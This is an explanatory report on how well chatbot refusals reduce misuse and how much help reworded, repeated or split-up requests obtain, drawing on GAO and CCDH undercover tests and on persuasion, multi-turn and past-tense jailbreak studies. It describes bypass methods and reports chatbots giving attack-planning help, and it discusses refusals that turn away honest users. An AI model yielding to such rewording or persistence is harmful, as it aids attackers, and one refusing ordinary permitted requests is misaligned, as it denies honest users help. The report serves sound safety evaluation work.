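# How far chatbot refusals reduce the risk of misuse, and how much help a reworded request obtains

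## What refusals are meant to prevent, and how uplift is measured

A chatbot refuses when its training leads it to decline all or part of a request. AI companies train their models to refuse because a model that can help a student through a chemistry course can also help someone who wants to make a weapon, and the company cannot see who is typing. They worry most about large-scale harms. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, deals among other things with help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with attacks on critical infrastructure. In everyday use, chatbots also refuse requests involving ordinary crime, hate speech and other people's private data.

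A refusal is meant to lower the chance that someone does harm. Whether it does so depends on whether the person gets the help anyway and how useful that help is to them. Most published safety figures measure only whether the model gave the answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out formally. It builds an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. After its first stage of training, on text from the web, a model has no habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit in a second stage, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good answers, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training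 makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In a newer variant, another AI model compares the answers using written principles.

This training makes refusals more likely but does not guarantee them. A model will very probably refuse a request that resembles the refusal examples, but a refusal becomes less certain as the resemblance weakens. The model also retains the underlying knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes "surface-level behaviors" and leaves the underlying capabilities alone.

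Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined which part of an answer safety training changes. They gave 330 harmful instructions to small open models from Meta and Google. Meta's safety-trained chat model began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers forced the same model without safety training to begin its replies with a refusal phrase, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a reply. The versions with and without safety training differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

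Their explanation is that human-written examples almost never show a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer, so the model gets little practice at stopping late. Anyone who can retrain the model can also easily remove its habit of refusing. A few steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. These models are old and small, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the systems of 2026.

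*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes refusal training as teaching a boundary based on the user's apparent intent. It shows a different weakness in a much stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model refused a technical request that was worded suspiciously, but fully answered a request for the same information that sounded like it came from an engineer.

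OpenAI responded by grading the answer instead of the asker. It trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A plainly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful, and a safe but useless one gets little, so the training favours general information without the dangerous specifics. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that this made answers to ambiguous requests safer, while answers to openly malicious requests were about as safe as before. The resulting behaviour is still a tendency learned from examples. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, still describes refusal-centred safety as shallow and brittle, but it relies on Yuan and colleagues for that claim, not on new tests.

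### Four kinds of control

Refusals rarely work alone. Companies surround the model with other controls, which differ in what they act on and at what moment.

| Control | Acts on | When | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the request | before the answer | a purpose that the wording hides |
| Classifier | the text of prompts and answers | before or during the answer | harm spread over several innocent-looking texts |
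| Monitoring | the account and its history | usually afterwards | whatever the person obtained before the review |
| Access limit | the person | beforehand | a vetted person with bad intentions, or a borrowed account |

A classifier is a separate program that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It can stop an answer while the model is still generating it. Monitoring means reviewing use across conversations and accounts, and can lead to a warning, a ban or a report to the police. An access limit is a rule on who may use a model or a capability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who, for vaccine work, get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

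Others group safeguards differently. The Forum puts classifiers and monitoring under one heading. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, separates safeguards within the system from safeguards on access, and adds a third class for measures that keep both effective over time. This report treats monitoring separately because a ban that comes days after an answer does nothing about what the person has already copied.

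It can be hard to tell from the outside which control stopped a request. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, count any uninformative reply as a refusal, whether it comes from the model's training or from a classifier in front of it. A refusal rate defined this way may credit the model with refusals that came from the classifier. The difference is sometimes visible, as when Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put the same request to four consumer chatbots. Anthropic's Claude refused every version, Meta's product blocked the conversation before it could start, Google's Gemini supplied harmful content and ChatGPT fell in between.

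### Three ways around a refusal

A bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to give help it refuses when asked directly. For example, a jailbreak might get a restaurant's chatbot to reveal the house sauce recipe that the owner told it to keep secret.

- **Rewording** is asking for the same information in another form, tone or framing, or for another stated purpose. The customer asks for a shopping list for a dinner party at which the sauce will appear.
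- **Persistence** is continuing to ask. The customer puts the plain question again in twenty new conversations and waits for one to go differently.
- **Decomposition** is splitting the task into parts that each look harmless. The customer asks which vinegar the kitchen buys, another day how long the sauce simmers, and another day whether it is safe for someone with a mustard allergy.

Rewording can work because whether a model refuses depends on the request's apparent intent. The US standards agency NIST, in its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), calls safeguards "often brittle" because models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone reframes them. Repeating a request can work because answers are sampled randomly. Qi and colleagues point out that enough sampling may eventually produce a reply that does not begin with a refusal,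 and in a model with shallow safety training, little then prevents the rest of the harmful answer. Splitting a request across several messages is difficult for both refusals and classifiers to catch, since no single message contains what they are meant to detect.

*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes attackers who move a conversation towards harmful content in small steps, and others who use one AI system to reword a request until another accepts it. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, about one in three sustained conversations aimed at harmful content produced some. In GAO's undercover tests, reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), testers triggered safeguards on all four platforms and got past them on each.

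### Uplift and residual uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of completing a task with the model, compared with the best means available without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

Residual uplift is the same difference once a safeguard is in place and the person is trying to get past it.

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British institute looks at bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses the term for weapons risks without defining how to measure it, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant a change from one model version to the next.

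Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also compare performance with the AI to performance with conventional tools, but they divide the first by the second instead of subtracting as in the formula above. A ratio of 1 means the AI had no effect. They want any such experiment to include three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Comparing the last two shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

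A ratio is useful for comparing tasks scored on different scales, but less useful for measuring risk. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent gives a ratio of 5, while raising it from 40 to 60 per cent gives a ratio of only 1.5. Yet among a hundred people who try, the first change adds four successes and the second adds twenty. If the unaided chance is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability.

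Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which changed its name in February 2025, compared models with "existing tools such as internet search". But the best alternative might now be another company's chatbot, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that some AI companies have begun to measure their added risk against competitors' models instead of against a world with no AI. This is the right comparison for measuring what one more refusal achieves today, but a poor one for judging the industry as a whole, because every company can then find that its own model adds almost no risk.

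### Why a high refusal rate can leave much uplift in place

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of bypass attempts that produce the forbidden content, according to a judge, which is often another AI model.

Some invented numbers show how far these can sit from residual uplift. Say a novice has a 10 per cent chance of success at some harmful project with books and search engines, and 30 per cent with an unguarded model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Now add a safeguard, let *q* be the chance that the person gets past it eventually, and assume that anyone who fails goes back to the books. Then

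residual uplift = *q* × 20 points.

If the model refuses 99 per cent of the time and the person asks once, *q* is 1 per cent and the residual uplift is a fifth of a point. If the person asks a hundred times at the same refusal rate, and each try is independent, *q* rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the residual uplift rises to nearly 13 points. If monitoring closes the account after ten tries and the person does not open another, *q* is just under 10 per cent. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real tries are not independent: a model may refuse some requests every time, and a good rewording may work every time.

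The 99 per cent figure is suspect because it comes from a list of test requests. Lists heavy with openly malicious wording test the model where its training is strongest, and real misusers have no reason to reveal their intent. Bowen and colleagues also note that testing a model with its safeguards in place gives only a lower bound on the harm, since nobody can try every way around them.

The risk a refusal removes also depends on how much the answer would have helped. If a textbook contains the same information, refusing removes little risk, even if the model refuses every time. NIST observes that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model, and that controls on physical materials may matter much more. Refusals protect most where the model is much better than the alternatives, and a failure to refuse also does the most harm there.

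*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a companion article to the paper by Bowen and colleagues, gives an older comparison of two real models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both complied with fewer than 15 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests, but on a test of the underlying knowledge o1 scored 70 to 75 per cent and Gemini 45. The two look alike on compliance alone, yet someone who got past o1's refusals would have had a better-informed helper. Test scores do not measure uplift, however, and the researchers had no versions without safeguards to work with.

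### Why a bypass can mean little uplift

Even if *q* is 100 per cent, the residual uplift is zero when the model adds nothing to the person's chances. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out forbidden content, mostly cannot detect this. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that such exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely show what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

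Getting past a refusal can also make a model's answers less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax, and a novice may not notice the errors. Even a correct answer covers only part of a job that may also need materials, equipment and practical skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory protocol, which left little room for AI to improve the results, and false details from the AI about the equipment misled some of the volunteers who used it. The study tested only one protocol, and a harder task would leave more room for improvement.

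### Who is asking

Both *q* and the size of the uplift depend on the person, so it helps to keep three groups apart.

Casual misusers ask in plain words, perhaps on impulse, and retry once or twice at most. A refusal probably keeps most of them from getting the answer, at least from that chatbot. For this group, the ordinary refusal rate is a fair guide to how well refusals work.

Determined misusers know little about the subject but will spend days trying to get help. They look up bypasses, reword their requests, ask again and open new accounts. A refusal mainly slows them down, and stopping them depends more on classifiers and on monitoring that can link their accounts. They may also have the most to gain from a chatbot's help because they start with so little knowledge.

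Experts know enough to ask for one missing piece in professional language that contains little to trigger a refusal or a classifier, and they can spot a wrong answer. They can also easily split a task into smaller requests because they know its parts. For many tasks their uplift will be small because they could manage without the model, but where it does help, they are better able than novices to use its answers. Identity checks and vetting may catch an expert outsider but still let through an expert with a respectable post.

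The AI Security Institute therefore advises developers to state which threat actors a safeguard is supposed to stop. Testing against actors who are harder to stop is difficult because, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a real attacker may put in far more effort than a test team. To compensate, they and their colleagues at Google DeepMind give testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds to beat. The test results can support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example for misuse. According to Shah and colleagues, testers can now measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but turning this difficulty into an estimate of overall risk needs more research.

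## Undercover tests of public chatbots by the GAO and the CCDH

In spring 2026, investigators from the GAO posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get each one to help plan an attack. All four refused at first, but each gave information that the GAO judged good enough to act on in under 12 hours. A few months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, ran a test with CNN in which researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots for help with violence. Eight of the ten helped more often than not.

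The two results concern different kinds of people, though they sound similar. GAO imitated someone who keeps trying after a refusal, while CCDH imitated someone who hardly hides what they want.

### How GAO ran its test

Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, requested the test. GAO worked on the audit from December 2025 to October 2026 and released the 61-page report in November, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

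Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Readers can't rank the companies from the published results, which label the platforms A to D instead of naming them. They also can't tell how a platform that complied in one scenario would have done in the other, because each was tested on only one.

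*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They opened with prewritten prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies. None worked on any platform. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last reply. They began on free accounts and later paid for Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok, which have higher usage limits. They would end a test once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

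A safety test made up only of those opening prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score. The later results differed because a person read the replies and worked out what to try next. GAO's report doesn't disclose its techniques, describing them only as common. They clearly included persistence. Anthropic's reply refers to testers who misrepresent the purpose of a request, which suggests that GAO also reworded its requests.

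The investigators may have known more about AI than the personas they used. They knew where to find published test prompts, had whole working days to spend, and could call on experts. A real novice could look up the same common techniques but might need more than 12 hours to make them work. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Each test ended as soon as the investigators obtained potentially feasible information, so it is unknown how much more they could have obtained in the remaining hours.

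### What stood in the way

GAO's prompts set off safeguards on every platform. The agency lists refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts as examples. The refusals came first and delayed the investigators by some hours. The usage limits on free accounts were a smaller obstacle, which they removed by paying.

Monitoring was the last safeguard to take effect. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after the testing had ended, too late to hinder the investigators. A suspension in the first hour or two would have hindered them more, though someone who can open one account under a false identity can probably open another. On two other platforms, parts of the chat history disappeared the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

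An identity check strict enough to detect an invented persona might have prevented the test. It would also have burdened every honest customer of four mass-market products, and it would not stop an attacker who signs up under their own name.

### What GAO meant by "viable"

Unlike most red-teamers, GAO also checked whether the harmful text was useful. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department and a director at an association of electric companies. The investigators visited locations the chatbots had suggested, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build a device, and GAO acknowledges that safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step.

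These checks turned up mistakes. Mascaro reports that in one case the roads were in the wrong place, and in another high walls would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who scouted the site would find such errors too. Errors in technical instructions are harder for a novice to spot, and GAO needed a specialist to judge those instructions.

Some plans were also more complete than others. According to Bot Mutiny, two platforms gave an exact date and time, one gave only a season, and one gave no timing.

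GAO called information "viable" if a person could probably carry out plans made with it. This did not mean that the attack would succeed, which also depends on factors such as traffic, weather and the police. GAO's summary is inconsistent about this. In one place GAO writes that the platforms produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", and in another that they produced "verified, feasible attacks". The evidence supports the first wording, because GAO verified information as far as it safely could, but nobody tried out an attack.

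### How much the chatbots added

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but argues that the platforms are a concern because they combined it into workable plans within hours, when a person would otherwise have needed weeks or months.

GAO's "weeks or months" is a judgement about uplift, which the test did not measure because GAO gave nobody the same task with only a search engine and a library. The judgement may well be right, since chatbots quickly pull scattered material together for all sorts of harmless purposes. But a controlled trial could find that a chatbot saves only days, or that many people without one never finish. The second finding would mean the chatbots are more dangerous than GAO suggests.

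How much saving time raises the chance of a successful attack depends on the attacker. A patient person who would have finished the research anyway gains speed and perhaps little else. But for someone acting on a grievance that would have faded within a month, saving a few weeks could decide whether they attack at all. Slow preparation also gives relatives, shopkeepers and the police more opportunities to notice something.

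The testers got all four platforms to comply, so if one company had fixed its product before the test, an attacker could have used one of the other three. Each chatbot may therefore have given attackers almost no help beyond what its competitors offered, even if the four together gave a good deal.

GAO made only one run per platform, so the results are weak evidence of how often such a run would succeed. If the true chance of success were 47 per cent on every platform, four successes out of four would still occur about one time in twenty. The evidence for any single platform is much weaker, because one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The test shows that a determined person can get this far on each of the four platforms, but not whether most would.

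According to ABC News, Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told reporters that misuse of the technology is a growing risk. GAO would have to repeat its tests to show whether the risk is growing, because one round in one season can't show that.

### The companies' replies

Each company answered GAO, and Mascaro quotes from the letters. Anthropic said it does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it takes the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, promised improvements with each release. The companies also told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring.

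Google's point is partly fair, because the tests were about seven months old when the public learned of them, and a safeguard can change in a week. But a newer model isn't always safer. Slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website, report an earlier CCDH comparison using prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Harmful content appeared in 53 per cent of GPT-5's responses and 43 per cent of GPT-4's.

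Rerunning the tests would be more informative than the letters. Ten runs on each platform would give a rough success rate for each company's current product and show whether the changes since spring made any difference. At 12 hours a run, this would take 480 working hours, or about three months for one investigator.

GAO redacted specific results and model information so that nobody could copy its work, and shared findings with companies that asked, ABC News reports. The redaction helps explain why Anthropic had difficulty verifying the result. It is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how bad the answers were.

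### Why nearly every answer can pass while the conversation fails

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy expectations. By that count, 99.1 per cent of the responses were acceptable. GAO nevertheless obtained information from ChatGPT that it considered viable for an attack.

Both findings can be correct, for several reasons. The simplest is that one bad answer may be all the person asking needs. Most of a long conversation consists of refusals, clarifications and small talk, which all pass and so lower the failure rate per answer. If a tester holds ten conversations of 32 answers each and gets one seriously harmful answer in each of three conversations, the failure rate is under 1 per cent of answers but 30 per cent of conversations.

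Another possibility is that the answers are harmful only in combination. If the restaurant customer splits the question about the secret sauce into innocent parts, a reviewer who checks each answer against the rule "do not reveal the recipe" would pass them all, and the customer would still learn most of the recipe. GAO's remark that the information was not new fits this explanation. If the facts were already public, a policy applied to single answers would allow many of them, and the harm would come from selecting, ordering and combining them.

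The two reviews also applied different standards, since OpenAI checked whether each response met its policy and GAO checked whether a person could act on what they had obtained. A policy has to accommodate students, journalists and novelists, so it will allow some answers that would also help an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give general information in such cases, and an investigator can collect a lot of it in 12 hours.

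Earlier messages can also affect how harmful an answer is. Directions to a public building are harmless on their own, but much less so if the person asking wrote about hurting people there twenty messages earlier. A grader who sees only the directions will pass them, but might not after reading the whole exchange.

OpenAI's figure still suggests that the model's training worked most of the time under sustained pressure, and that the company had few clear violations to fix. But the company was reviewing its own product against current policy. The figure is close to meaningless as an estimate of risk, because risk depends on what the person ends up with.

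Judging whole conversations is also difficult. GAO's investigators knew what they were after and could look back over a finished exchange, but a chatbot must answer or refuse each message before the next one arrives. If it refuses more readily as a conversation goes on, it will turn away more crime writers and security guards too. And because a person can start a new conversation whenever the old one goes badly, reviewing conversations one at a time may miss a pattern across the account.

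Even so, test results would be more informative if developers published both the share of answers that break policy and the share of conversations that end with something usable. The audit by Steel and colleagues, which counted sustained conversations, comes close to measuring the second share.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers wrote 18 scenarios involving school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They collected 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. Divided evenly, that would be four responses per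 chatbot for each scenario.

GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that the researchers posed as boys in the United States and Ireland. According to Android Authority, these personas seemed distressed and moved gradually towards violence. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the researchers planted clues in the prompts, including racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women. These clues gave the chatbots good reason to stop.

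Eight chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. ASIS reports that Perplexity assisted in 100 per cent and Meta AI in 97 per cent. The other six were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika. My AI and Claude refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently tried to dissuade the user, which it did in 76 per cent of responses, and it often referred the user to a crisis helpline when it refused.

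The score depends on what counts as assistance. Better Internet for Kids describes it as actionable information, such as maps, which is a much lower standard than GAO's. The boy may have been able to find a map in a minute with a search engine, so an answer can count as assistance and still give him no uplift. Perplexity is largely a search tool, which might partly explain why it always helped. But an adult who heard a boy talk about shooting people and then handed him a map would have done something badly wrong, however easy the map was to find. CCDH's figures measure that kind of failure better than they measure added capability.

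Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 responses per chatbot, the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is only two answers. Claude's 76 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and more if answers within a scenario tend to be similar. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too wide to be due to chance. The headline figure of eight in ten is less robust, because it depends on setting the threshold at half. A chatbot that helped with 49 per cent of such requests would fall below that threshold, though few parents would consider it safe.

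The most obvious missing control here was an access limit. According to Better Internet for Kids, there was no age verification or confirmation of parental consent. An age check might have kept a 13-year-old out or moved him to a stricter version, but it would not have stopped an adult from sending the same messages.

### What each design can establish

CCDH put the same scenarios to every chatbot many times, so unlike GAO, it can compare products and estimate how often each one helps. This makes its design the better one for a company that wants to know whether its model is worse than its rivals at noticing a user in trouble. CCDH's test is also closer to how casual misusers behave, since they ask more or less openly and don't study ways around a refusal. Gunmen in Florida and Canada may be examples. ABC News notes that, according to the authorities, they used AI to plan mass shootings,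 but it does not describe how openly they asked.

GAO's investigators could change their approach after each refusal, which let them find answers that a fixed script would miss. They kept going until they had something that specialists considered workable. CCDH's researchers counted answers and had no comparable test of whether a set of answers amounted to a plan. A chatbot could therefore score badly on CCDH's test by giving dozens of trivial facts, or score well and still give a persistent user one very dangerous answer.

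The two tests had three chatbots in common, including Claude, which did best in CCDH's comparison and in the audit by Steel and colleagues. A few months later, it complied with GAO's requests, as the others did. The tests used different model versions, scenarios and definitions of failure, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that improved its product only until it scored well with CCDH would have little reason to expect a better result in GAO's test. Refusing an adult who hides his intentions is a different and harder problem than recognising a boy who announces them, because the model has so little evidence of intent.

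## Experiments with reworded and repeated requests

GAO's investigators varied many things at once, including their story, their tone and the information they asked for. Other researchers ask for the same information each time and change only the wording, which shows how much refusals depend on phrasing.

### Persuasion

For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three models for help making regulated drugs. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each smaller than its maker's best model. All three ran in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

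The team tested seven principles of persuasion from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper. The principles include deference to authority, praise and appeals to a shared identity. For each principle, the researchers wrote prompts that used it and control prompts of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, drug, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied in 35.3 per cent of the control conversations and 51.3 per cent of the persuasive ones.

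An AI judge rated each answer as a refusal, a partial answer (one that named chemicals but left out quantities or temperatures), or a full answer. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73, which is good enough for averages over thousands of conversations. The scale measures how specific an answer is, so a recipe rated as a full answer can still be wrong.

The researchers ran a pilot on every candidate substance and kept six that the models neither always refused nor always explained. The 35 per cent therefore applies to borderline requests, where wording has the most room to matter, and is not an estimate of how often these models explain drug synthesis in general. The study provides much less evidence about requests that a model refuses every time, which ideally include the most dangerous ones.

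Compliance rose for all seven principles and all three models. The largest increase, from 47 to 83 per cent, came from making an easier, related request first. Praise and small favours each added only about seven percentage points. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the effect of a principle depended heavily on its wording.

The control prompts all asked about the same six drugs and none used the principle under test, yet average compliance ranged from 19 per cent for one principle's controls to 57 per cent for another's. That 38-point gap is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Incidental features of a prompt, such as its setting or format, apparently affect compliance a great deal, and persuasion may be just one of many ways to change those features. Meincke and colleagues favour a more psychological explanation, in which models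 learn habits of deference and reciprocity from human text, and training on human feedback then rewards cooperation. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports the most extreme case, in which an appeal to shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid from 6 to 66 per cent. The article also states that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance overall, which is slightly too high. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.9, and the compliance rate rose by less than half.

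In a preliminary study in 2025, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 per cent. The effect was smaller in 2026, perhaps because newer models are harder to persuade, and the researchers found remarks on flattery in some of these models' reasoning. The earlier study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

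The study was designed to measure only one safeguard, refusals. It compared prompts with each other rather than with a search engine or a chemistry library, so it gives no figure for uplift.

### Pressure over several turns

A user can follow one easy request with several more. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, researchers at the technology company Cisco did this in July 2026. They gradually steered conversations around the restrictions and obtained information on biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. By 2024, OpenAI's own testers had seen extended questioning lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

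The Next Web also reports success rates of 8 to 88 per cent across 15 models. Those figures match an earlier Cisco study that covered many kinds of harm, so they should not be read as success rates for biology. The biology test shows that three widely used products could be made to comply, but there is no published rate for how often this happens and no measure of how much the information would have helped anyone.

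In the earlier study, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each of the 15 models 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt between turns. The table gives attack success rates for six of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
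| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Amazon's three models did better over several turns than on single prompts, but the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. The single prompts came from a bank that Cisco had filled partly with prompts already known to work well, and many of them contained manipulations. So the table is good evidence that a single-prompt score predicts little about a longer conversation, but it does not measure how much an extra turn adds.

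An attack counted as successful if Cisco's evaluation process marked the attacker's objective as met. Conley and Chang did not recheck these yes-or-no labels, and they caution against treating the rates as rates of actual harm. The forbidden content also included profanity and hate speech, so an 88 per cent success rate overall could include a much lower rate on weapons. But the rates count attacks, and there were nearly five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations that produced something forbidden may be higher than the table suggests.

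Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that surround a finished product, so the results give little evidence of what a classifier would have caught. Cisco sells automated testing and guardrails for AI models and benefits commercially if customers believe that a model's own refusals are not enough, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study. Its commercial interest hardly explains the large differences between models, since Cisco would have little to gain from making some of them look good.

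Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies. Averaged over all models, the five main strategies each succeeded 20 to 30 per cent of the time, but for any one strategy the best and worst models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart. A developer's choices evidently have a large effect on how well refusals withstand these strategies, although no model in the study resisted every attack.

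### Why wording matters

Reworded requests succeed partly because the training examples have gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had an AI model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1 per cent of the direct requests, but 57 per cent of the reworded ones on the first try. Questions about the future worked less well. One explanation they offer is that refusal examples may more often concern future or hypothetical acts, so a question about history looks harmless by comparison.

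GPT-4o is an old model, and developers who have read the paper can train their models against this rewording. But Mukhopadhyay (2026) found in *PAST2HARM* that the rewording still worked on recent image generators, although the paper gives conflicting success rates. For newer chatbots, the closest figure comes from Conley and Chang, whose mild paraphrases succeeded 29 per cent of the time across the 15 models.

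More examples cannot solve the other part of the problem, which is that the user controls nearly all the evidence of intent. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask it means harm and copies the wording of the other 999. The probability of harmful intent, given the text, is then still one in a thousand, however well the model interprets it. Refusing the question turns away 999 honest people to stop one, and answering it helps the person who means harm along with the rest.

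A stated purpose helps to separate these people only if lying about it is difficult, and anyone can type a false job title. Proof of employment is harder to fake, but a model can't get that from the wording of a request.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Every new wording is also another try. If a model refuses 95 per cent of rewordings and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

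1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The answer changes a lot if the tries are not independent. In each of the invented cases below, the first try has a 5 per cent chance of success.

| Assumption | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries are independent | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| A quarter of requests succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 17% | 25% |
| One request in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |
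| The chance rises by one point after each refusal | 5% | 30% | 96% |

The two middle rows describe correlated refusals, where someone who has been refused once has probably picked a request that the model will refuse again. For a given average refusal rate, this variation between requests can only lower the chance of eventual success.

In the past-tense experiment, repeated tries succeeded less often than they would have if each try were independent. With a 57 per cent chance on the first try, independent tries would have passed 90 per cent by the third. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached only 88 per cent after 20 tries, and success rates across their models often began to level off after about ten. Twelve of the 100 requests failed all 20 times. More tries might have worked, since 100 tries each were enough to get an answer to every request in a different set of 50.

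Scoring each request by the best of many tries also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, then over 20 independent tries it will record a success for about a third of the requests that received only harmless answers. The choice of judge made a large difference here too. GPT-4 counted 88 successes on GPT-4o, and a model from Meta counted 65.

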